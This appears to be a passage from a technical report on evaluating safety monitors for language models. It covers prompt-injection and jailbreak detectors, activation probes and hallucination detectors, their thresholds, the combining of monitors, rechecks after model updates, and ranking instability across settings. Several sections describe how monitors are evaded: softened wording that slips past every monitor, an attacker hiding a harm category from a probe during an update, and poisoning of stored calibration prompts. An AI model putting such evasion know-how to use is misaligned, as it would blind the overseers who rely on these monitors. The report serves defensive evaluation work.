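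Google DeepMind explicitly weighted false alarms against missed attacks when it chose a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) gave a weight of 50 to the false-positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate on attacks, and 2 to the false-positive rate on harmless security questions. They set each probe's threshold to minimize the weighted error on validation data. They also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

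No probe design was best on every test set. One standard probe raised no false alarms on very long harmless prompts, but it missed 87.9% of the attacks in long prompts. The selected design missed 3.0% of those attacks and flagged 1.2% of the harmless prompts. Results depended much more on the design than on the random starting point, which is a reason to spend a limited testing budget on more kinds of probe before trying more starting points.

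### Testing on real inputs

The most direct way to avoid being misled by a benchmark is to test monitors on inputs from the deployment. Mittal and Mittal advise developers to repeat the comparison on the model they will ship. Liu advises measuring false alarms on the agent's own tool outputs and calculating how many tasks they would block. At default thresholds and with no attack present, PIGuard would block 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks, Sheltron 28.9%, and Horizon-Labs none.

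A developer can measure false alarms before the monitor can block anything by running it in a shadow deployment, where it scores real traffic but its flags have no effect on users. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) used one to test Anthropic's defenses against jailbreaks. The new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for its predecessor. If attacks are rare, almost all flags are false alarms, so the flag rate gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate without labels.

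Measuring detection is harder because real attacks are scarce. Suppose one detector catches 60% of attacks and another 50%, and they disagree on 30% of attacks. A paired test then needs about 230 labelled attacks for an 80% chance of showing a significant difference. For a 5-point gap with the same disagreement rate, it needs about 930.

Choosing among candidates without a large labelled set is an unsolved problem in machine learning generally. *AgentSSL* (2026), a study of agents that write machine-learning programs, describes two approaches: ranking candidates by statistics that need no labels, and labelling a small number of the most informative cases. Statistics based on agreement between detectors are risky here, because detectors can make the same mistakes.

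The second approach suits a comparison of two detectors with fixed thresholds, because only the items on which they disagree affect which is better. Suppose detectors A and B disagree on 120 of 10,000 items. The developer labels only those 120, and finds 30 attacks among the 50 items that only A flagged and 12 among the 70 that only B flagged. A therefore catches 18 more attacks and raises 38 fewer false alarms (20 against 58). The developer still doesn't know how many attacks both detectors missed.

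Past traffic also can't show how a monitor will perform against someone trying to defeat it. Liu's attacks all come from fixed benchmarks, and Liu expects an attacker who targets a particular detector to lower every detection rate. Cunningham and colleagues tested their systems against deliberate attackers by paying people to break them. Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts on an older system and two in 226,000 attempts on a newer one. The newer system's rate is less than half the older one's, but if both were equally vulnerable and each discovery were independent, chance would still favor the newer system by at least this much about a quarter of the time. Even a very large test may find too few vulnerabilities to rank two good systems.

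### Preferring a steady second-best

A detector that never ranks first but rarely does badly is attractive when the configuration is uncertain. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 catches 60.9% of injections on AgentDojo, 60.8% on tau-bench and 31.7% on BIPIA. Wolf Defender catches 73.8%, 90.8% and 3.5% on the same benchmarks. Wolf Defender has the higher average (56.0% against 51.1%), but Prompt Guard 2's worst result is much better.

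Horizon-Labs catches more injections than Prompt Guard 2 on all three benchmarks, so Prompt Guard 2's steady results aren't a reason to choose it. Its results are also steady only if you set a new threshold for each benchmark. At Biswas's fixed threshold, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 3.3% of injections in BIPIA's documents.

The case for choosing the more consistent detector is strongest when the leading detectors are nearly tied. Kramár and colleagues selected a probe with a weighted test error of 2.64% over a variant with 2.50%, because the variant's error bars were much wider. When they resampled their training runs, the selected probe beat the variant 48% of the time, so choosing it sacrificed almost no performance. Computing requirements can also break a tie. In Mittal and Mittal's small test, a simple measure of word overlap between sampled answers was statistically indistinguishable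 from semantic entropy, which needs a second model to compare meanings.

### Combining detectors

Flagging an item when either of two detectors does can catch attacks that one would miss, but it also combines their false alarms. Suppose each detector catches 60% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 50% at 0.5%. If their false alarms don't overlap, each has to run at 0.5% to keep the pair within 1%. If their misses are independent, 25% of attacks get past both, so the pair catches 75%. If both miss the same attacks, the pair catches 50%, fewer than either detector alone at 1%. The pair catches more than a single detector only if fewer than 40% of attacks get past both.

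Karne (2026) found in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that this condition often fails. The test used 344 harmful requests that Gemma-4-31B refuses when the wording is blunt but answers when the wording is softer. Seven monitors, including text guards and probes, each had a threshold set for 1% false positives on ordinary prompts. The best single monitor missed 153 of the requests.

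The best pair let 108 requests through, but its combined false-positive rate was 1.8%, and at that rate the best single monitor let through 116. When Karne held each pair's combined false-positive rate to 1%, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single monitor if a request was flagged whenever either monitor flagged it. Averaging the two monitors' scores helped for one pair, which let 133 through. All seven monitors together let through 184, more than the best one alone. In 15 of the 21 pairs, the two monitors missed the same requests more often than they would have if their misses were independent, as did the five reasoning monitors in Duzan and Stickland's test.

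Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic tested a linear probe and a separate text classifier on a fixed set of jailbreaks. They found that the two picked up partly different signals, and that combining them could protect better than either alone. Their final system uses a probe to screen all traffic and sends suspicious conversations to a combination of a probe and a classifier. According to Anthropic, this system adds about 1% to the computing required, compared with 23.7% for the first version.

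Combining a probe with a text classifier isn't enough by itself, since Karne's pairs included such combinations. Karne's results may conflict with Anthropic's because Karne chose requests whose soft wording tends to fool every monitor, or because Anthropic built its components to work together against jailbreaks. A developer therefore has to test its particular pair on the attacks it most needs to catch.

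In a cascade, one detector can flag a case without the other's agreement. Kramár and colleagues let a probe decide the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower error than either detector alone, although the error bars were wide, and it cost about one-fiftieth as much as running Flash on everything.

Requiring both detectors to flag an item reduces false alarms but not misses. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) recommends this rule when the detectors raise different false alarms, and accepting a flag from either one when they miss different cases. Its example is weak evidence for this advice, because one of the two detectors made no errors on the test on its own.

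For hallucinations, Bouchard and Chauhan combined uncertainty scores in a weighted average, tuning the weights on graded answers from each dataset. The combination ranked first or second by AUROC on four of six datasets. It clearly beat the best single score by F1 only on GSM8K (0.62 against 0.58), trailed it on PopQA (0.49 against 0.53), and was within 0.01 of it on the other four. The combination is a safe choice because its F1 never trailed the best single score's by more than 0.04, but a developer with enough graded answers to tune the weights could also use them to find the best single score.

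### Fixing the configuration and rechecking it

A developer can reduce the number of relevant configurations by fixing the model version, prompts, decoding settings and input format. But providers retire old versions, and the developer can't control what users and attackers send.

Some changes are minor enough to ignore. The same model can produce slightly different activations when the server's batch size changes, because rounding differs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found this noise harmless to probes that read the prompt. But once the model starts writing, the noise can change the text and therefore what a probe reads.

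Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. To decide which probes to check first, Duan trained a predictor on information available before testing the updated model, such as the type of update and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, the predictor found up to 38 percentage points more of the badly degraded ones than simpler methods did. On a model it hadn't seen, it was barely better than a table of past averages, so it can help prioritize checks but can't replace them.

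A simple check that needs no new labels can catch most threshold failures. Shire and Kim used the mean and spread of scores on stored harmless prompts to estimate the false-positive rate after an update. In their first group of updates, this check flagged 91.8% of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, and correctly passed 89.8% of the others. A check based on AUROC flagged only 1.9% of the cases with such a change.

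Neither check is enough if an attacker can influence the update. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who tried to hide a single category of harmful prompts from the probe. The attack worked on one of three categories, in three of five runs, without triggering either check. Testing the probe on labelled harmful prompts from each category did expose it. The stored harmless prompts also need protection. If an attacker replaces 10 of 1,000 with harmful prompts that score very high, those ten use up the whole 1% allowance for false alarms when the developer sets a new threshold. The probe then catches at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

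Judges need a similar check when their version changes. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, compared old and new versions of three models that scored machine-learning research proposals. The new Qwen version was more lenient, while the new Mistral version gave 93% of the proposals the same score. Zhang and Yang suggest making about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before using a new version. If nearly all the scores are the same, the developer should not deploy the new version. If the order of the items has changed more than it does between repeated runs of one version, the developer should rescore the old items. If the scores have shifted without reordering the items, recalibration is enough. The items have to come from the judge's own task, because the Mistral judge still distinguished good from bad when it reviewed code.

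### A procedure

1. List the configurations expected in use, with a rough weight for each, and estimate the cost of a miss and a false alarm. Check whether any candidate's training data came from one of the benchmarks.
2. Discard detectors that fail everywhere. ProtectAI v2, for example, catches at most 10.1% of injections on any of Liu's three benchmarks at 1% false positives.
3. Run the remaining candidates on real harmless inputs, at least 299 of them for a 1% limit. Set each threshold on these inputs, then count blocked tasks on a separate sample.
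4. Compare the candidates on the same labelled attacks with a paired test. If the test can't separate the leaders, choose the cheaper or steadier one.
5. Calculate each candidate's maximum regret, then repeat the calculation with each configuration left out. If the winner changes, as it did without AgentDojo, find out whether the deployment resembles that configuration.
6. Add a second detector only if the pair beats the best single one at the same total false-positive rate.
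7. Record which changes void the choice and what to recheck after each:

| Change | What to recheck |
|---|---|
| Batch size | Nothing, for probes that read the prompt |
| Quantization | False alarms, and detection on a sample of labelled attacks |
| Fine-tuning or a new model release | Threshold, detection in each category of harm, and the order of the candidates |
| New version of a judge or guard model | Scores on a fixed set of items from the same task |
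| New prompt, tool, input format or token limit | False alarms on the new inputs, then the order of the candidates |
| New kind of attack | Detection by every candidate that passed step 2 |

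## What an evaluation report should state about its settings

Before relying on a published ranking, a developer needs to know which settings produced it and whether the order held under other settings. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) proposes a simple measure of how often the order changes. The paper ranks three language models rather than detectors, but the measure works for any two systems scored under the same configurations.

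### The reversal rate

Suppose researchers compare detectors A and B over a grid C, which contains |C| configurations. Let N₊ be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N₋ the number in which B does. The reversal rate is

min(N₊, N₋)/|C|.

This is the share of configurations whose winner differs from the majority winner. If detector A wins 9 of 12 configurations and detector B wins the other 3, the rate is 3/12, or 0.25. The highest possible rate is 0.5, when each detector wins half the configurations.

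Two researchers who each picked a different configuration at random would name different winners more often than that, about 41% of the time. The 12 configurations form 66 pairs, and 9 × 3 = 27 of these contain one win for each detector.

A reversal rate of zero means only that the order never strictly reversed within the grid. Detector A might have won six configurations and tied the other six. The result also doesn't cover configurations outside the grid. If A won all 12 configurations in a random sample of those a developer might use, detector B could still win in up to 22% of the full set, at 95% confidence. Researchers seldom draw their grids at random, so that limit usually doesn't apply.

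A loss by 0.001 counts as much as a loss by 0.2 in the reversal rate, so a rate above zero doesn't prove that the ranking really changed. If two detectors were equally good and independent noise decided each of the 12 comparisons, the reversal rate would average 0.39. A report therefore needs to state the size of each difference and its interval as well as the rate.

### Three models under 48 configurations

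Li, Fan and Zhuang tested Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B on five benchmarks. They varied the prompt template (four versions), the number of worked examples in the prompt (zero, three or five) and the decoding setting (always taking the most likely token, or sampling at a temperature of 0.3 or 0.7). They scored the answers in two ways. In free-form scoring, the model writes an answer and a program extracts the label. Log-probability scoring compares the probabilities the model gives to a fixed list of answers, so sampling doesn't apply.

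Four of the benchmarks have 36 free-form and 12 log-probability configurations each, and CrowS-Pairs allows only log-probability configurations. The grid has 612 cells across all models and benchmarks. The table shows the highest reversal rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible model orders occurred.

| Benchmark | Subject | Rate, all settings | Orders, all settings | Rate, core settings | Orders, core settings |
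|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 0.479 | 5 | 0.407 | 4 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.438 | 4 | 0.407 | 3 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 0.354 | 5 | 0.444 | 4 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 0.292 | 6 | 0.333 | 5 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 0.250 | 3 | 0.000 | 2 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 configurations give a different ranking from the majority for one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator can produce any of the six possible orders of the three models by choosing the settings. Five of these orders are possible with the core settings, which leave out the two less standard settings for these benchmarks, a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning and sampling at a temperature of 0.7. The sixth order requires the temperature of 0.7.

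Part of the instability on TruthfulQA comes from mixing the two scoring methods. With free-form scoring alone, the highest rate is 0.361. With log-probability scoring alone, it is zero, because all 12 configurations give the same order. An evaluator who tested only those 12 could have reported a stable ranking.

These rates don't estimate how often published comparisons would reverse, because the researchers picked the grid by hand. The models are also small and close in ability, which makes reversals easier. Their average scores on BBQ are within 0.033 of one another. Each benchmark used one fixed sample of at most 295 items, and the rates count every difference, however small. In a limited check on TruthfulQA, the models' order in each of four configurations stayed the same on three subsamples, apart from one tie.

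The researchers also ran four configurations on larger models from two of the families, Qwen and Yi. The gap between Qwen's best and worst scores on XSTest shrank from 0.346 at 7B parameters to 0.068 at 32B, but on TruthfulQA it grew from 0.494 to 0.631. Yi's gaps changed in the same directions. Larger models may therefore be less sensitive to settings on some benchmarks, though this test compared the spread of scores, not the order of models.

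### A disclosure card and its weakness

Li, Fan and Zhuang suggest publishing a "GRID card" with each score. The card lists the exact settings, the range of scores over a named grid, and how often the result changes from pass to fail at a threshold set by someone else. It also lists how closely the rankings agree and what the evaluator did not vary.

An evaluator who chooses the grid can manipulate the card's results. In the 12-configuration example, suppose all three of A's losses occur at a low temperature with one set of questions. Leaving out that combination lowers the reversal rate from 0.25 to zero. Keeping it but adding 24 near-copies of configurations that A wins lowers the rate to 3/36, or 0.08. The researchers acknowledge the problem and say someone other than the party making the claim should control any card used for governance. Publishing the grid before testing also helps,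 unless the evaluator has already tried the settings in private.

Even an accurate list of settings may not be enough to reproduce a score. Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.460, 0.617 and 0.677 on TruthfulQA in three common evaluation packages with nominally identical settings. The packages compare different sets of candidate answers, and they may also have drawn different questions.

Errors in the code can matter even more. An earlier version of the researchers' program cut the end off long prompts, which could remove the question. Fixing this and seven other bugs changed one score by 0.51. A report should therefore identify the version of the code it used, and preferably publish that code.

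### One common pipeline or many settings

*OpenHalDet* (June 2026) compares 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets with fixed settings, using the same answers and labels for every detector. Detectors that need extra samples all use the same five, drawn at temperature 1.0 and top-p 0.9. The papers that introduced these detectors had tested them on different models and datasets, so readers could not compare their published scores directly.

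When detectors are tested in a shared pipeline, differences in prompts or answers can't explain the result. The test therefore shows which detector does better under the pipeline's settings, but not whether the order holds under other settings. *OpenHalDet* used one sampling temperature, so it could not have found the ranking reversals in Wang and colleagues' temperature test.

It varies the monitored model. The table gives average AUROCs over the 17 datasets for three detectors that read internal states. SAPLMA and MIND are neural classifiers, and SEP is a probe trained to predict semantic entropy.

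| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.784 | 0.745 | 0.757 | 0.733 |
| MIND | 0.757 | 0.755 | 0.742 | 0.757 |
| SEP | 0.778 | 0.635 | 0.622 | 0.692 |

SAPLMA beats MIND on two models and loses on two, for a reversal rate of 0.5. These gaps are at most 0.027 and come from a single random seed, so they may be noise. SEP drops much further, from third on Llama-3.1-8B to ninth on Qwen3-8B, out of 17 detectors counting the two versions of SelfCheckGPT separately.

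Standardizing the pipeline can also change the detectors. *OpenHalDet* trains MIND on labelled answers, although the original method needs no labels. It also uses the test data to decide whether a high or a low score means a hallucination, so a detector with an AUROC of 0.40 would be reported as having 0.60. This is probably why none of its averages by task type is below 0.50, whereas Agnimo and colleagues found several uncertainty scores with AUROCs well below 0.50 on RAGTruth. A developer who deployed such a detector without labelled examples would not know to reverse its scores.

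Testing detectors under several configurations shows whether their ranking holds across those configurations, but the result depends on who chose them and why. It also doesn't show which configuration is closest to a particular deployment. Researchers can combine fixed and varied settings by giving every detector the same answers within each configuration, then repeating the comparison under several configurations.

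### A minimum report

Most of the evidence for these eight items comes from cases described earlier.

| Item | What to state | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Prompts, decoding settings, dataset, labelling rule, detector settings and code version | TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 0.217 between packages with the same nominal settings |
| Choice of grid | What varied, what stayed fixed, who chose the settings and when | Leaving out AgentDojo made Sheltron the choice instead of Horizon-Labs under three decision rules |
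| Paired differences | The gap between detectors in each configuration, with a 95% interval | Five of six pairs reversed in Mittal and Mittal's test, but each AUROC rested on 5 to 12 correct answers |
| Rank agreement | Kendall's tau, separately for each setting varied | For uncertainty scores, tau was at most 0.13 between tasks but up to 0.71 between models |
| Detection rate | The share of positive cases caught at a stated false-positive rate, as well as AUROC | On Llama-3, MTK had a higher AUROC than a linear probe but caught 24 points fewer jailbreaks at 1% false positives |
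| Source of the threshold | The data used to set it, and the false-positive rate it gives on the test data | A threshold set for 1% on direct prompts made Prompt Guard 2 flag 14.5% of harmless documents |
| Training-data overlap | Any test inputs, or inputs from the same source, in a detector's training data | PIGuard, trained partly on BIPIA, caught 95.1% of injections there and 2.1% on AgentDojo |
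| Model version | The release and numerical precision of the monitored model and of any judge | Replacing a Mistral base model with its chat version raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1% to 15% |

The next table shows an example of a completed report. **All of its details are invented.** The report covers five hallucination detectors for a customer-support assistant. The top two are A, which measures disagreement between sampled answers, and B, which is a probe.

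| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Exact configuration | Main configuration: system prompt 1, temperature 1.0, billing questions. Ten extra answers for A. Human labels. Code version 1.4, published |
| Choice of grid | Three system prompts, temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0, and questions about billing or product manuals: 12 configurations. The test team published the list on March 2, before the first run. Not varied: language, number of extra answers |
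| Paired differences | AUROC of A minus B: +0.06 (0.03 to 0.09) in the main configuration; −0.05 (−0.08 to −0.02) on manuals at 0.1 with prompt 1. A leads in 9 of 12 configurations and loses on manuals at 0.1 with all three prompts. Reversal rate: 0.25 |
| Rank agreement | Mean tau for the five detectors: 0.87 between prompts, 0.60 between question sets, 0.47 between temperatures |
| Detection rate | At 5% false positives, A catches 41% of wrong answers and B 33% in the main configuration. On manuals at 0.1 with prompt 1, A catches 18% and B 27% |
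| Source of the threshold | For the row above, 600 separate correct answers from each configuration. If the main configuration's threshold stays in place, A flags 9% of correct answers on manuals at 0.1 and B flags 6% |
| Training-data overlap | B's training data includes 40 of the 1,000 billing questions. Without them, A's lead in the main configuration is 0.07 |
| Model version | Assistant model 2.1, 8-bit weights. No other version tested |

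With these results, a developer would choose A for billing questions at a temperature of 1.0 and B for manuals at 0.1. If the report had given only the main configuration, the developer would have used A for both.

### What official guidance recommends

Several of these items already appear in official guidance, though mostly for tests of models. *Best Practice* (2026) is from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators record the model version, the company serving the model, the code version, the prompts and the sampling settings. It also recommends repeated trials, confidence intervals or similar measures of uncertainty, and a check for test material in the training data.

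The document calls preregistration best practice, meaning that evaluators write down and approve their experiments before they start working with the model. They should also tune prompts on separate data from that used for the final results, and the document refers to a protocol from the UK AI Security Institute for this. Evaluators should keep a record of the settings they tried and discarded.

None of these practices requires evaluators to report how a ranking changes across settings, so an evaluator could follow them all and still publish a ranking that holds in only one configuration. The guidance mainly covers tests of what models can do, and excludes tests of safeguards. It has no rules for setting a detector's threshold or reporting its false-positive rate.

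The network built on a draft from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026. The draft's practices are voluntary, and it includes a section on analyzing and reporting results. In February, NIST published a separate report that used results from 22 language models to show how statistical models can estimate uncertainty and break down the variation in benchmark scores. Similar methods could help separate real changes in a detector ranking from noise.

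Developers can voluntarily follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code requires model evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity. External validity means that the results also hold under real-world conditions. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) adds that the methods used to draw out a model's abilities must match its expected use. Stating the exact configuration would help make an evaluation reproducible, and a grid of settings based on the intended deployment would help with external validity.

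Official testing could also reduce the overlap between test data and training data. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a NIST program that withholds its test data until the evaluation. The program will start with models that process both images and text.

### Cost and smaller grids

Each added setting multiplies the number of configurations. Li, Fan and Zhuang needed 1,764 runs for their 612 cells because they ran every sampled configuration with five random seeds.

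Some additions to an evaluation take much less time than others. In a timing test on a 3B-parameter model, *OpenHalDet* reports that computing perplexity for up to 100 examples took about 4.5 seconds, while most detectors that use five extra answers took more than 430 seconds. Researchers can store those answers and reuse them to try another detector, metric or threshold rule, but they have to generate new ones for a new prompt, temperature or model version. Classifiers that screen inputs for prompt injections don't need the monitored model's answers, so testing them on more benchmarks takes little extra time.

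Evaluators often save money by starting from one configuration and changing one setting at a time. This would reduce the 48 configurations in *SafetyRepro* to nine, but it misses reversals that appear only when two settings change at once. In the invented report, it would cover five configurations: the main one, the two other prompts, the lower temperature and the manuals. A wins all five, because B wins only when the lower temperature and the manuals are combined. Testing the main configuration and four others drawn at random would include at least one of B's wins 79% of the time.

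Such combinations also mattered in the real grid, where Li, Fan and Zhuang attribute 41 to 54% of the variance in free-form scores to interactions between two factors, such as the model and the prompt template.

A very small grid can show that a reversal occurs, but it can't measure how common reversals are. When the researchers kept only four configurations, the highest reversal rate was 0.5 on four of the five benchmarks. Any two-to-two split among four configurations gives that rate, so a report should state "two of four" as well as 0.5. On CrowS-Pairs, only two configurations remained and both gave the same ranking, although the full set of 12 had a reversal rate of 0.25.

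The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leaves open which practices evaluators with little money should put first. For detector rankings, it is sensible to vary the task or benchmark first, since this often changes the order most. Temperature is also worth testing early when only one of two detectors relies on disagreement between samples.
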